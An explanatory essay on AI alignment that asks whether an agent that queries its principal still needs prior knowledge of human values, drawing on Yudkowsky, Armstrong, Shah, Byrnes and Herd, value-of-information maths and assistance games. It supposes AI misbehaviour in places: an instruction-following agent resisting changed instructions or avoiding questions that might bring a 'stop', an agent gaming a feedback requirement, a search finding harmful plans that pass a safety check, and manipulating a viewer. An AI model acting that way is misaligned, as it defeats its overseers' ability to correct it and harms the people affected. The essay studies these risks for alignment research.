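# Whether asking people what they want removes the need to know their values

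## The argument that safe help requires all of human values, and the reply that the AI can ask

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Much of it concerns the relationship between an agent, which is the AI system that acts, and a principal, who is the person the agent acts for and can ask questions. A principal may tell an agent to book a flight, repair a program or, in a common thought experiment, get somebody out of a burning building. The instruction leaves out nearly everything else the principal cares about. Someone who asks for the cheapest flight to a wedding also wants to arrive before the ceremony, but would not think to say so.

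Some alignment researchers think an agent has to know all or nearly all of the values people leave unspoken before it can safely do even a small job. A common reply is that the agent can ask. It can put a query to the principal, meaning any question that comes before the action, including a request for approval, and use the answer in place of the knowledge it lacks. People manage with each other this way. An assistant in a new job knows little about the boss and still does little harm, mostly by checking first. But the assistant already knows a good deal about bosses in general, and whether asking removes the need to know someone's values depends on what the asker has to know already.

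### Two projects for learning what people want

In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two kinds of value learning. In ambitious value learning, the AI system learns a person's very long-term preferences well enough to pursue them on its own. It could carry on if the person died tomorrow, and could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would have wanted if humanity disappeared. In narrow value learning, the system learns the person's smaller, current goals and their instrumental values, which are things they want for the sake of something else. For example, it learns that she wants an appointment for Tuesday and would rather not inconvenience anyone, or that she wants a bug fixed without introducing new ones. It may fix mistakes that she would recognise as mistakes, but it does not replace her plans with radically different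 ones that might serve her deeper aims better.

Rohin Shah (2019), in *What is narrow value learning?*, instead distinguished narrow from ambitious value learning by domain. Narrow value learning produces the behaviour people want over a limited range of situations, with no guarantee about new ones. The range can be tiny (which foods someone likes) or very wide (their short-term and long-term life goals), and when it covers all possible inputs, the result looks much like ambitious value learning. Shah counted plain imitation as narrow value learning because he cared more about what the system does than about whether it holds an explicit list of preferences. A commenter pointed out that Christiano's definition excludes imitation. Shah agreed that the definitions differ but thought they referred to the same thing. For most purposes they can be combined. Narrow value learning is then learning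 what someone wants within a limited task or domain, including their subgoals, and ambitious value learning is learning everything they value, well enough to pursue it without them.

The narrow project is attractive because the ambitious one raises questions that people cannot answer themselves. Christiano's examples include how to balance one's own welfare against other people's, which kinds of creatures to care about, and population ethics (the ethics of how many people there should be and what lives they should lead). He doubted that there is a unified "what I want" in many of these cases. He also thought the narrow project would achieve more than it appeared to. People have fairly robust instrumental goals, such as staying in effective control of the AI systems they deploy, and an agent could pursue those with all its ingenuity, gathering data and querying its users as conditions changed.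 This is a version of the reply that the AI can ask. But in the same Arbital article, Christiano worried that a sufficiently clever machine will make plans no human would have thought of, and that perhaps only the ambitious project can cover them.

### How the small project turns into the large one

According to the collapse argument, which starts from that worry, serving a narrow wish safely requires knowing the full range of human values, so the narrow project becomes the ambitious one.

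The argument goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), he imagined an Outcome Pump, a device with a tiny time machine inside that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The user gives each outcome a probability of reset. If heads has a 99% chance of reset and tails 1%, heads survives one time in a hundred and tails ninety-nine times in a hundred, so the odds go from 1:1 to 99:1 in favour of tails.

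The user sits in a wheelchair outside a burning building with their mother inside. The pump does not accept English, so the user shows it a photograph of her and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, quickly moving it away from the centre.

Yudkowsky then considered what happens when the user patches the wish. If the user forbids explosions, their mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. If the wish also requires that she live, she could still be burned, or traumatised by a giant purple monster that rescues her. The user would also have to specify whether the family dog may die while fetching a fireman, and whether her life is worth every surviving copy of a Bach fugue. Each patch reveals another value that the user held all along and had no reason to mention. Yudkowsky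 concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

The story also contains something close to a query. The pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and every wish automatically counts a press of that button as an outcome to avoid. This seems to guarantee that the user will approve of the result, but a burning beam flattens the user before they can reach the button. The pump satisfies the condition exactly as written, even though the user never approved of the result.

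The argument is that any goal can be achieved by many methods, and a powerful agent will consider methods that the principal never imagined. Every method has side effects, which may affect anything the principal values, and nobody can tell beforehand which values a given method will affect. So an agent that lacks one of those values will, given enough tasks, choose a method that violates it.

The argument's first step depends on how hard the agent searches. One objection to the story is that ordinary rescues are far more common than explosions that fling people out of buildings, so a pump that only reweights the odds would usually deliver the rescue. Suppose, for illustration, that a rescue has a one in ten chance and such an explosion one in a million. The explosion becomes the likelier result only if the wish favours it over the rescue by more than 100,000 to one. The objection seems right,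 and it means the argument applies much less to an agent that sticks to common ways of doing things. It applies most to an agent that searches for extreme outcomes, because a strong enough preference for distance outweighs any difference in base rates.

Some later retellings turned the parable into a claim about what AI systems would fail to understand. *value is complex and fragile*, a retelling for general readers, warns against picturing advanced AI as a "super-butler" and remarks that a mind which did not evolve alongside humans would not know to keep squid, gamma rays and Toyotas out of a cake. This has turned out to be wrong about language models, which learn such things from human writing. Yudkowsky added a note to his essay in May 2024 to say that it concerns how complex a thing people would have to get a superintelligence to want, and has no bearing on what it could predict or understand.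 The difference matters for asking, because an answer gives the agent information but cannot make it care about that information. Anyone who relies on asking therefore has to assume an agent that already wants to act on the answer.

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, gave the argument a more general form in 2021. He was responding to the hope that people could first build an AI that does any task safely and add human values afterwards. Yudkowsky's test case for such an AI was to put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate without wrecking the world. Armstrong granted that an AI that managed this would probably be safe, but he argued that "safely" already depends on human values. A powerful agent cannot avoid affecting the world, so its designers have to ask it to avoid large or dangerous effects, and human values determine which effects count as large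 or dangerous.

In his example, an agent notices that its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. Killing every human would displace far less mass, but nobody would want the agent to do that to correct the orbits. People are indifferent to some enormous changes, such as which of countless possible people are born because their parents met on one day rather than another, and they care intensely about some tiny ones. No physical measure of impact therefore separates the changes that matter to people from those that don't.

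Even the list of things that do not matter can change. Armstrong's list included chaotic changes in the weather, but a reader objected that people leave the weather to luck only because they cannot control it. If an agent could foresee that running a fan for a few minutes would steer a hurricane into a city, the fan would matter a great deal. Armstrong answered that people would still be indifferent to most shifts, such as the same weather arriving six days late. Both points hold, and the reader's strengthens the collapse argument, because the more an agent can foresee, the fewer of its side effects count as luck.

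### The reply that the agent can ask

Both versions of the argument show that any one of these values may turn out to be relevant, but not that the agent must hold them all in advance. The conclusion would not apply to an agent that could find out which value was relevant when it became relevant, and asking is a proposed way to do that.

In the discussion that followed, Rohin Shah agreed with Armstrong that a safe AI will contain some information about human values. He considered this a weak conclusion, since GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, already contained a great deal. He did not think it followed that designers must build in all of human values, because he thought they could aim for an AI that does what a well-motivated human would do in the same position. Armstrong offered a hard case in which the agent realises that its actions will cause people to deploy one design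 of advanced AI rather than another, and that either will push the world into uncharted territory. Shah answered that a good personal assistant would know to tell the principal about the two possibilities, help them decide by giving true and useful information about the consequences of each, and ask which they preferred.

Shah also offered fallbacks for when asking is difficult. If the order of the questions would change the answer, the agent can ask people how they want to be asked. If time is short, it makes its best guess. He expected that most of the remaining cases, in which a very competent AI fails because it lacks some human value, would either not come up or not matter much. One failure he had in mind was an AI that injects someone with heroin because it predicts they will then want more heroin. Another was an AI that is unsure whether someone would prefer to explore space or stay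 on Earth, guesses Earth, and does something irreversible about it. One honest question prevents either failure, provided the agent goes by what the person says now. Shah treated threats and manipulative arguments as a different kind of problem, in which the AI knows well enough which outcomes are bad and the difficulty is something else.

In the same discussion, Steven Byrnes described an agent that does nothing by default. It would make a cup of tea if asked, but in a trolley problem, where every option harms somebody, it would leave the decision to its supervisor. He compared two jobs that a principal might give an assistant. The first is to help as much as possible while being very sure to avoid anything the principal would find catastrophic, and the assistant may always do nothing when in doubt. The second is to distil the principal's preferences into a formula and maximize it in every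 situation, however bizarre. Byrnes thought the first job was basically doable, with a lot of watching and a lot of questions early on, and the second very hard.

Seth Herd's *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* proposes that AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level ability or better) should "do what I mean and check". The agent's central goal is to follow its principal's instructions as the principal intended them, and it checks before doing anything consequential. Herd compares it to a perfect employee. When she is first asked to prepare a report, she confirms which report she will prepare, where she will get the figures and when she will finish. Even if she is certain that her boss deep down wants a holiday, she will not arrange a month's cover without asking. When told to set up a European division, she brings back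 possible plans before committing to any, because each would open and close different opportunities.

Herd says that such an agent learns only what its principal tends to mean by what they say, not what the principal wants. His own examples make that hard to accept. The employee told to raise sales of one model refuses to do it at the expense of another, because she recognises her boss might not want that. She asks about the holiday because she knows how people feel about having such things decided for them. These are beliefs about what someone wants, and without them she would not know when to stop and check.

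In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd still favours the approach but thinks it is harder than he first did. He points out that an agent whose top priority is the last instruction it received has a reason to resist anything that would change that instruction, since a change would leave the task undone. By the same logic, it has a reason not to ask questions whose answer might be "stop". Herd's best fix is to have the agent put the next instruction ahead of the present one, but he admits that this leads to a ranked list of standing orders, which feels like a clumsy hack. A commenter on the same post argued that an agent asked to do something that might harm third parties has to weigh those harms, which requires an understanding of human values. Herd agreed that it would need "at least a pretty good grasp" of them.

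### Six centimetres to the right

Armstrong replied to both Shah and Byrnes in a second post, *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?* (Armstrong, 2021), for which he credits discussions with Rebecca Gorman. Against Byrnes, he argued that an agent's behaviour and its results can both be ordinary while the link between them is not. For example, the agent might make a normal-looking video to persuade someone of something reasonable, but use a colour scheme that happens to hypnotise that particular viewer.

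Arguing against Shah, Armstrong first asked how much the requirement to seek feedback achieves by itself. A hostile superintelligence would treat it as a minor obstacle. An agent that cared only about satisfying the requirement might fill the universe with imitation humans who constantly give it feedback. The proposal therefore depends mostly on the agent being "well-motivated", and Armstrong next asked what an agent needs to be well-motivated about asking.

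In his example, a machine about to move asks, "Shall I move six cm to the right?" The question is usually a pointless formality, but it is vital when a cat is trapped between the machine and the wall. The movement is the same size in both cases, so the machine cannot tell them apart by measuring its own action, just as measuring displaced mass could not distinguish effects on the orbits from effects on the human race. To know when to ask, the machine has to sort effects into those that matter to people and those that do not, and according to the collapse argument, this sorting is the part that requires human values.

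Making the agent ask every time does not solve this problem. The principal would soon stop reading the questions, and a principal in another room would say yes because they cannot see the cat.

Armstrong wrote that people would want a well-motivated agent to ask them when an issue is important to them, to ask in the way that best brings out their genuine preferences, and to interpret their answers correctly. He said this would be much easier for an agent that already knows those preferences, and thought it "not clear at all" that any other agent could do it, but he offered no proof. A commenter replied that a human, Alice, could do all of this for Bob without knowing what Bob would value on full reflection. The commenter thought she could probably help an alien too, making some mistakes but no catastrophic ones. Armstrong doubted that she could help the alien. He said she would need a theory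 of mind for it, meaning a working model of what it believes, wants and means, and would otherwise be projecting human assumptions onto it. The commenter thought that learning such a model would be her first job. Bob is the easier case because Alice starts with a model of human beings, which she did not get by asking Bob.

### What asking consists of

The cat is useful for taking asking apart, because the attempt can fail at five different places.

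1. The agent has to notice that something at stake matters. It must register the cat, and register it as more than an obstacle of a certain softness.
2. It has to decide whether the matter is worth a question. A cat in the way is worth an interruption, a cushion probably not, and a cushion that belonged to the principal's late grandmother perhaps.
3. It has to word the question. "Shall I move six centimetres?" and "Shall I move, which will crush the cat?" describe the same action and will get different answers.
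4. It has to get an answer, from a principal who is within reach, is paying attention and has a view.
5. It has to extend the answer to new cases. A "no" about this cat presumably covers the neighbour's cat. It may or may not cover a mouse, and it should not stop the machine from ever moving again.

The agent gets new information from a query only at the fourth step. It takes the other steps using what it already knows, including what it learned from earlier answers. Those steps may require different kinds or amounts of knowledge, and an agent could be good at wording questions but very bad at noticing when to ask them.

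### Three claims the reply might make

People who say "it can just ask" may mean any of three things, and the evidence bears on them differently.

They may mean that an agent that asks needs no knowledge of values at all. The cat example is enough to refute this claim, and no one in the dispute held it. Shah conceded at the outset that such an agent needs some knowledge of values. Herd comes closest to the claim, but only in how he describes his agent.

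Those who reply that the AI can ask may mean that an AI that asks needs to know less about human values. Byrnes's cautious assistant, for example, has to recognise that an action might be unacceptable, which looks like a smaller task than ranking every possible outcome from best to worst. Armstrong answered that even making tea safely involves so many trade-offs that an agent able to judge them would have very little left to learn about human values.

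Or they may mean that the agent can acquire the same knowledge later, one case at a time, as its work requires. They can then accept the collapse argument's point that nobody can say beforehand which values a task will touch, because nobody would have to. The agent may also need less knowledge in total, since an agent working for one person will only ever encounter a small part of what that person cares about. The risk is that the agent will ask only after it has done damage, and in the heroin and cat examples the answer would then be useless.

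In the post with the cat, Armstrong writes that all sides agree an AI can be aligned without knowing all of human values, so long as it has enough "structural assumptions" to work out the rest as needed. He doubts that a system of human feedback can serve as that structure, because feedback works best when the agent is already well aligned with the people giving it. But he suggests a mixture, in which other methods make the agent well-motivated enough to ask sensibly, and the answers teach it more about what people value, which improves its next questions. If that works, it isn't a problem that the agent must know something before it can ask. People still disagree about how much it has to know before its first question.

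## Deciding whether a question is worth asking

The decision whether to ask is the easiest place to examine how much an agent has to know before its first question. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, has an exact rule for this decision, based on the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning an answer before acting rather than after. The agent has to calculate this value from its own beliefs about what the principal wants, so the rule doesn't avoid the collapse argument, even though it doesn't mention human values. If those beliefs are poor, the agent will either ask about everything or never ask.

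### What an answer is worth

Suppose an agent can choose among several actions *a*, and U(*a*) is how good each would be for the principal. A question costs *c* and may bring any of several answers *y*. Then:

value of asking = E_y [ max_a E[ U(*a*) | *y* ] ] − max_a E[ U(*a*) ] − *c*

E is an average weighted by the agent's own probabilities, and max_a picks the action with the highest average. To get the first term, the agent imagines each possible answer, finds the best action given that answer, and averages the values of those actions, weighted by how likely each answer is. The second term is the value of the best action it can choose now. The first term is never smaller than the second, because the agent can always ignore an answer. The two are equal when no answer would change what the agent does, and then the question isn't worth even a little time or trouble.

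Suppose that, for the machine about to move six centimetres with a cat behind it, moving has a value of 1 if the principal does not mind the side effect and −999 if they do. Staying still has a value of 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. Let *q* be the machine's estimate of the probability that the principal minds.

Moving without asking is worth (1 − *q*) − 999*q*, or 1 − 1000*q*. If the machine asks, it moves when the principal doesn't mind and stays still when they do, so asking is worth (1 − *q*) − 0.1, or 0.9 − *q*.

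| Chance that the principal minds | Move without asking | Ask first | Stay still | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0 | move |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | ask |
| 1 in 2 | −499 | 0.40 | 0 | ask |
| 19 in 20 | −949 | −0.05 | 0 | stay still |

Asking is better than moving when 999*q* exceeds 0.1, which means *q* is above about 1 in 10,000. Asking is no longer worthwhile when *q* is above 0.9, because the principal will almost certainly say no and the machine may as well stay put without asking.

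Whether to ask depends on how much the principal would mind as well as how likely they are to mind. If the thing behind the machine is a cushion, and the loss from crushing it is 9 instead of 999, asking is worthwhile only if *q*, the chance that they would mind, is above 1 in 90. So the machine needs a rough idea of how bad each outcome would be before it can decide whether to ask, and it can't get that from the answer, which comes after the decision.

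Researchers have started to build this calculation into language-model agents. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had agents weigh the expected gain from a question against the effort it requires from the user. They tested the method on 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules for each task, with a margin of up to 1.36 points of utility when questions required a lot of effort.

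*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a method in which an agent estimates a question's value entirely from its own model of the user. The agent samples a possible intention from its current beliefs about the user, simulates how a user with that intention would answer, updates its beliefs and works out what it would then do. A language model proposes several questions and the agent keeps the best. The agent also considers acting straight away and letting the user correct it, which is often the easiest way to find out what somebody wants. That would not work for the cat, because the correction would come after the damage.

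The designers of a benchmark can work out whether a question is worth asking because they know the missing facts. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a test in which an agent has to make a plan from a request and incomplete records, while an operator holds the missing facts. The designers set up each decision as an optimisation problem, so that a solver can compute how much worse the plan gets if a given fact stays hidden. They also include control facts that leave the best plan unchanged, to catch agents that ask about anything missing. Outside a benchmark, nobody can do this calculation with the true facts, so the agent has to rely on what it believes a missing fact would change.

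The value of information is different from its amount, though the two are easy to confuse. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a model to write questions by rewarding it for how far the answer shifted its probabilities towards the user's true goal. This helped somewhat: in one comparison on simulated retail and airline tasks, an agent completed 15.4% of tasks with no questions, 14.9% when an untrained model asked about four questions per task, and 17.8% when the trained model asked about one.

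But the reward doesn't depend on the stakes. In the cat example, an answer is worth most, 0.999 before its cost, when *q* is 1 in 1,000. That answer carries only about a hundredth of a bit of information, because the machine already expects the principal not to mind. At *q* = 0.5, the answer carries a full bit but is worth half as much. An agent that seeks only information will tend not to ask about unlikely disasters.

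### An agent that cannot tell the dust from the cat

Moving six centimetres has many effects besides the one on the cat, such as stirring up dust, warming the floor slightly, making a faint noise and changing the shadow on the wall. For a machine that knows nothing about what people care about, *q* is 0.5 for each of these effects. Asking is then worth 0.4 and both alternatives are worth less, so a machine that considers the effects one at a time will ask about every one of them, including the dust.

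Now suppose the move has 10,000 such effects, and the machine gains 1 only if the principal minds none of them. Asking about all of them would lose 1,000 for a gain of 1, so the machine does nothing. Stopping at the first objection would save some questions, but it hardly helps. With only three effects, the chance that the principal minds none is 1 in 8, so the expected gain is 0.125, while the expected loss from asking is 0.175 even if the machine stops at the first objection. A machine that knows this little about what the principal minds therefore does nothing even with three effects.

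A machine that knows the principal might care about the effect on the cat, and is nearly certain that nobody cares about the other 9,999 effects, asks only one question. Its knowledge of people's values lets it skip the rest.

This takes more certainty than the threshold of 1 in 10,000 suggests, because that threshold applies to a single effect considered alone. If there are 10,000 effects that each carry a risk of 1 in 20,000, no single one is worth a question, but there is a 39% chance that the principal minds at least one of them. Moving is better than staying still only if the total risk is below 1 in 1,000, which is about 1 in 10 million per effect when spread evenly over 10,000 effects. People have this sort of confidence about specks of dust, and they got it from a lifetime among other people rather than from asking.

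To soften the result, the machine could ask about everything in one question, though someone would then have to read it all. It could also learn as it goes, so that after ten answers about dust it stops asking about dust. That would greatly reduce the number of questions, but only if the machine groups effects the way people do. People see dust on the floor as much like dust on the table, but not much like dust in someone's eye or on a laboratory lens. A machine that sorted effects by mass or distance would apply an answer to the wrong cases.

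### When no answer would change the plan

The opposite failure comes from too little doubt. Suppose one action is best under every hypothesis the agent holds about what the principal wants. Whatever the answer, the agent's beliefs will be some mixture of those hypotheses, so the same action will still be best. The first two terms of the formula then cancel, and the value of asking is minus the cost. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) similarly states that a question's information value cannot be positive if the answer does not change the agent's beliefs, what it has authority to do, or the value of its later actions. It lists authority separately because a question can also obtain permission, which an employee may need even when sure the boss will agree.

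A machine that treats the cat as a soft obstacle has *q* = 0, so asking is worth −0.1 and it moves without asking. Its calculation is correct, and is the same one a well-informed machine does for a cushion nobody wants. So "ask when uncertain" does not protect against mistaken values that the agent is certain about.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) looks for a way to make an agent uncertain about what people want when it should be. In its example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot called Rob to reach a target. She writes a reward function, a rule that scores every route. It favours short routes and prefers dirt to grass, because those are the terrains she expects Rob to meet. Then Rob meets lava, which the function scores arbitrarily. A robot that takes the function literally may drive straight in. It considers only one possibility for what Alice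 wants, so it has no reason to ask her about the lava.

The proposed remedy is to treat the written reward function as evidence about what Alice wants. The robot assumes that she chose a function that leads to good behaviour in the world she had in mind. If *w* stands for what she truly wants, *w̃* for the function she wrote and *M̃* for the training world, the model is:

P(*w̃* | *w*, *M̃*) ∝ exp( β × average true reward of the behaviour that *w̃* produces in *M̃* )

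β represents how good the robot assumes Alice is at writing reward functions. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer what she might have wanted from the function she wrote. Her training world contained no lava, so a function that punishes lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour there. The robot therefore can't tell from her function which of the two reflects what she wants, and it remains unsure about lava while being fairly sure about grass.

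Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world with no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards. Robots that reasoned backwards in this way entered the lava less often than robots that took the score literally. This held even in a harder version where Rob had no lava detector, only 50 raw sensor readings whose pattern differed between terrains. Both kinds of robot did worse when Alice's score depended on a classifier that forced every square into one of the three categories she knew. The literal robots did worse because the classifier labelled some lava squares as "target". The robots that reasoned backwards had to work out what Alice wanted from terrain the classifier had already sorted, which made it harder for them to tell where they should be unsure.

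Rob did not ask Alice anything in these experiments. He avoided the lava by choosing the route that scored best under the least favourable hypothesis. He had to plan this way because a robot that maximises its average score ignores its uncertainty. Suppose crossing a patch saves time worth 1 point, and the patch itself is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. Crossing scores +1 on average, so the robot crosses. If it could ask first and lose only 0.1 points, it would cross only on a good answer and score 5.4 on average, because the answer would resolve the uncertainty that averaging ignores.

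Planning for the worst case also has a drawback, since Rob would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that it would be key for Rob to use his doubts to ask the designer further questions. They also found that the worst case is undefined until someone chooses a point of comparison. If the robot's starting position counts as zero under every hypothesis, an uncertain robot stays where it is. In their tests, the robot did better when zero was set to the value of the kind of terrain it had met in training. The cat example also assumes that staying still has a value of 0, which would be wrong for a machine blocking a fire exit.

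It is uncertain how well this method would work beyond a grid. Lava is the only new thing in Lavaland, so a robot that doubts whatever is new doubts only lava. In a house or an office, nearly everything differs a little from the training world, and a robot that doubted all of it would face the 10,000 effects again. The method also needs the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the candidates from the start. If Rob could only score terrain by how much red, green and blue it contains, probably none of his candidates would come close to what Alice wants.

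### Assistance games

The same group had already given the more general framework, the assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced it under the name in the paper's title. An assistance game has two players, a human and a robot, who receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a prior, a set of probabilities over the possible values of θ, which both players know. They take turns or act at the same time, and the robot learns about θ from what the human does.

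The robot isn't required to learn or ask, but it does so when that raises the reward it shares with the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, if the two play as well as possible together, the robot's choices need to depend only on the current state of the world and its current belief about θ. Asking a question is then one more action, which the robot takes when the change in its belief is worth more than the delay.

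An agent sometimes needs to learn little about what a person values. In one of their examples, the human wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Fifty of each is worth 50 whatever θ is, while 90 paperclips are worth 90θ and 90 staples are worth 90(1 − θ). Making only paperclips is therefore best if θ is above 5/9, making only staples is best if θ is below 4/9, and making 50 of each is best in between. The robot needs to know only which of these three ranges θ falls in.

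Suppose the robot thinks every value of θ is equally likely and, unlike in the original example, can ask a question. Without asking, it makes 50 of each, for an expected value of 50. Learning θ exactly would raise the expected value to 67.8, and asking only "do you prefer paperclips?" would raise it to 67.5. One yes-or-no answer therefore gives nearly all the benefit without telling the robot how strong the preference is. If the robot already knew that θ lay between 0.45 and 0.55, it would have no reason to ask anything, even though it still wouldn't know which of the two she prefers.

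This is good evidence that an agent can learn values one case at a time, as its work requires. The robot asks only about preferences that bear on its present plan. But its prior already limits what it can learn, because it assumes that the human cares about two things and that one number, θ, describes how she trades them off. If she also hates the noise of the stapling machine, no value of θ can represent that, so the robot will never ask about the noise or learn about it from her answers about paperclips.

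The prior therefore has to give the right possibilities more than zero probability, and the designer has to include them or find a way for the agent to generate them. Because the prior doesn't have to specify which possibility is true, the designer has less work than if they had to build in all of someone's values. How much less depends on how hard it is to list everything a person might care about.

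Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, dropped goal inference altogether because the candidate goals are hard to list. Their assistant instead tries to increase a person's ability to control their surroundings, whatever that person's goal is. This may suit somebody reaching for one of many objects on a table, but it seems less suited to the cat, whose death would hardly reduce what its owner can do.

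Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) noted in *AssistanceZero* that researchers had explored assistance games only in simple settings, partly because larger ones need an accurate model of how people behave. A language model has a much broader prior than any designer could write out, because it learns from what people write about things like cats, noise and dust. That prior may well contain most of what an assistant needs to know. If so, the knowledge that the collapse argument requires would have come from human writing before the agent asked its first question.

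### Possibilities the agent has not conceived

Being unsure whether the principal minds something is different from never having considered whether they might. Economists encountered this distinction when they studied contracts. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, use the example of a man who has a house built without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wants. He doesn't know that the regulations forbid it, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know, so he has no reason to call the city.

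Economists usually model knowledge with a set Ω of states, where each state is a complete description of how the world might be. An event E, such as "the regulations forbid the driveway", is the set of states in which it is true. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows E, and U(E) the set in which it is unaware of E. Dekel and colleagues required unawareness to have these properties:

- An agent that is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that it does not know E.
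- An agent never knows, of a particular E, that it is unaware of it.
- An agent that is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

In the usual models, an agent also knows whatever is true in every state. Together, these assumptions rule out any unawareness.

Suppose the man is unaware of E. By the third property, he is also unaware that he is unaware of E. By the first, he therefore does not know that he does not know that he is unaware of E. But by the second, he does not know in any state that he is unaware of E. Because he lacks this knowledge in every state, he must know that he lacks it, which is a contradiction. So nobody in such a model is ever unaware of anything.

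Relaxing the last assumption does not help much. Dekel and colleagues also showed that the result holds even if agents only have to know the obvious truths about propositions they are aware of, such as "if it rains, it rains". An agent in a standard model that is unaware of one thing is still unaware of everything and knows nothing.

An assistance game is a model of this standard kind. The robot may be very unsure about θ, but it always knows the full range of values θ could take, so it can identify what it doesn't know. If we prove in such a model that the robot will ask whenever asking is worthwhile, the result covers only questions about possibilities already in the model.

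The 1998 result covers only one class of models. Dekel and colleagues sketched an alternative that uses states as the agent sees them, in which a proposition the agent has never considered is neither true nor false. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) developed a general version for several people that allows unawareness. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) disputes that the 1998 proof establishes its conclusion. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that standard models may serve well for two of them. Economists can therefore describe an agent with blind spots, but an outside description doesn't tell the agent what it has missed, and the formula for the value of information still needs a probability for each answer.

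One way round this is to ask an open question, such as "Is there anything I should know before I move?" An agent could do so if it knew there was something it was unaware of. Dekel and colleagues find such knowledge plausible, though they rule out an agent that knows exactly what it is unaware of. The agent can't estimate the question's value by imagining the answers, but it could use past experience. If one open question in fifty has saved the principal a loss of 10, the next should save about 0.2 on average, twice the loss from asking in the cat example. The agent could ask without knowing that cats exist, but the question would help only if the principal happened to think of the cat.

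## Whether noticing that a choice matters is easier than settling it

An agent that knows about cats can notice the trapped cat and ask about it directly, rather than rely on an open question. Noticing is the first of the five steps of asking, and the reply to the collapse argument works only if noticing is much easier than working out what the principal would want done. If an agent had to know nearly all of someone's values before it could tell that one of them was at stake, asking would do little to reduce what it had to know.

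### Why flagging looks easier

Suppose an action can have ten outcomes. An agent that settles every choice between them has to know how the principal would rank them, and there are 3,628,800 possible rankings. An agent that only flags choices for the principal has to sort the outcomes into those that are obviously fine and those that might not be, and there are 1,024 ways to do that. The ranking, together with the point on it where the principal starts to object, determines the sorting, but the sorting doesn't determine the ranking. So an agent can know to ask before crushing a cat without knowing whether the principal would rather lose the cat or an antique vase.

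The agent's detector can also be crude and still be useful, as long as it errs toward flagging too many choices. With the values in the cat example, one crushed cat is as bad as nearly 10,000 needless questions.

Steven Byrnes described a cautious assistant that does nothing when in doubt, and he thought it would take designers much less work than an AI that learns everything Alice values. He took Armstrong to be picturing a long list of things Alice cares about, such as keeping her teeth, watching football and having a pretty view, where every entry takes the designers the same effort. A list long enough for caution would then be almost as long as the complete one, so the designers may as well finish it. Byrnes thought instead that an AI could form a decent concept of what people widely regard as uncontroversial by watching a lot of YouTube videos, and the designers would then have to make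 it want to stay within that concept. More complicated norms would require more videos but no more work on the AI's motivation, while learning Alice's own quirks would take a lot more work.

He also suggested a check in which the agent accepts a plan only if it matches each of several descriptions, such as "I'm causing destruction" and "the supervisor wouldn't like this", by less than 1%. If a plan to solve global warming also looks like pushing the world into uncharted territory, the agent has a reason to ask its supervisor, who might approve the plan. If no plan passes, the agent does nothing, so people have to keep it away from jobs where doing nothing is dangerous, such as driving or running the electric grid.

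A commenter objected that a search for plans that pass such a check will find bad plans that pass it. Suppose the check wrongly passes one harmful plan in a thousand. An agent that considers a handful of ordinary plans will rarely come across a harmful one that passes, but an agent that searches through a million harmful plans will find about a thousand that do, and it will pick whichever scores best on its task. The commenter concluded that the agent cannot use the criteria to generate its ideas. The plans have to be fairly sensible before they are checked, which limits how much of the safety can come from noticing.

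False alarms also add up when real problems are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 threatens something the principal cares about, and the detector catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. In 1,000 actions it will raise about 51 questions, about 50 of them needless. If the harm at stake is as large relative to the burden of a question as in the cat example, asking is still well worth it, provided that the principal reads every question with equal care.

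### Whether noticing already takes values

Philosophers have argued about whether someone can see what matters in a situation without already having a whole moral outlook. In 1985 the Kant scholar Barbara Herman treated noticing what matters as separate from deciding what to do, a view that *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?* (Tsu 2020) describes and criticises. In Kant's ethics, people test a plan by asking whether everyone could act on it. But they need to describe the plan first, and a description that leaves out the lie may well pass. Herman argued that people already have "rules of moral salience", each of which marks a feature, such as lying, stealing or keeping a promise, as morally significant. These rules come before the test and do not settle what to do. If she was right, an agent could use a fairly short list of features to flag and leave the verdicts to somebody else.

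Tsu objects that any feature can matter in the right context. Yellow shoelaces normally have no moral importance, but they do if you promised your girlfriend to wear them on a date. Doing something on a Tuesday matters if that is the day of the funeral of a friend who died saving your life. No finite list of rules could include every such feature.

Herman could reply that only the promise matters in itself, and the shoelaces matter because of it. Tsu finds this implausible, because someone who sees that a promise matters but not that its content matters is hardly committed to the promise. Herman could instead say that taking promises seriously includes being alert to what they are about. Tsu answers that a man worn out after a long day may overlook his shoelaces and still be serious about his promise, which he shows by changing them as soon as his girlfriend reminds him.

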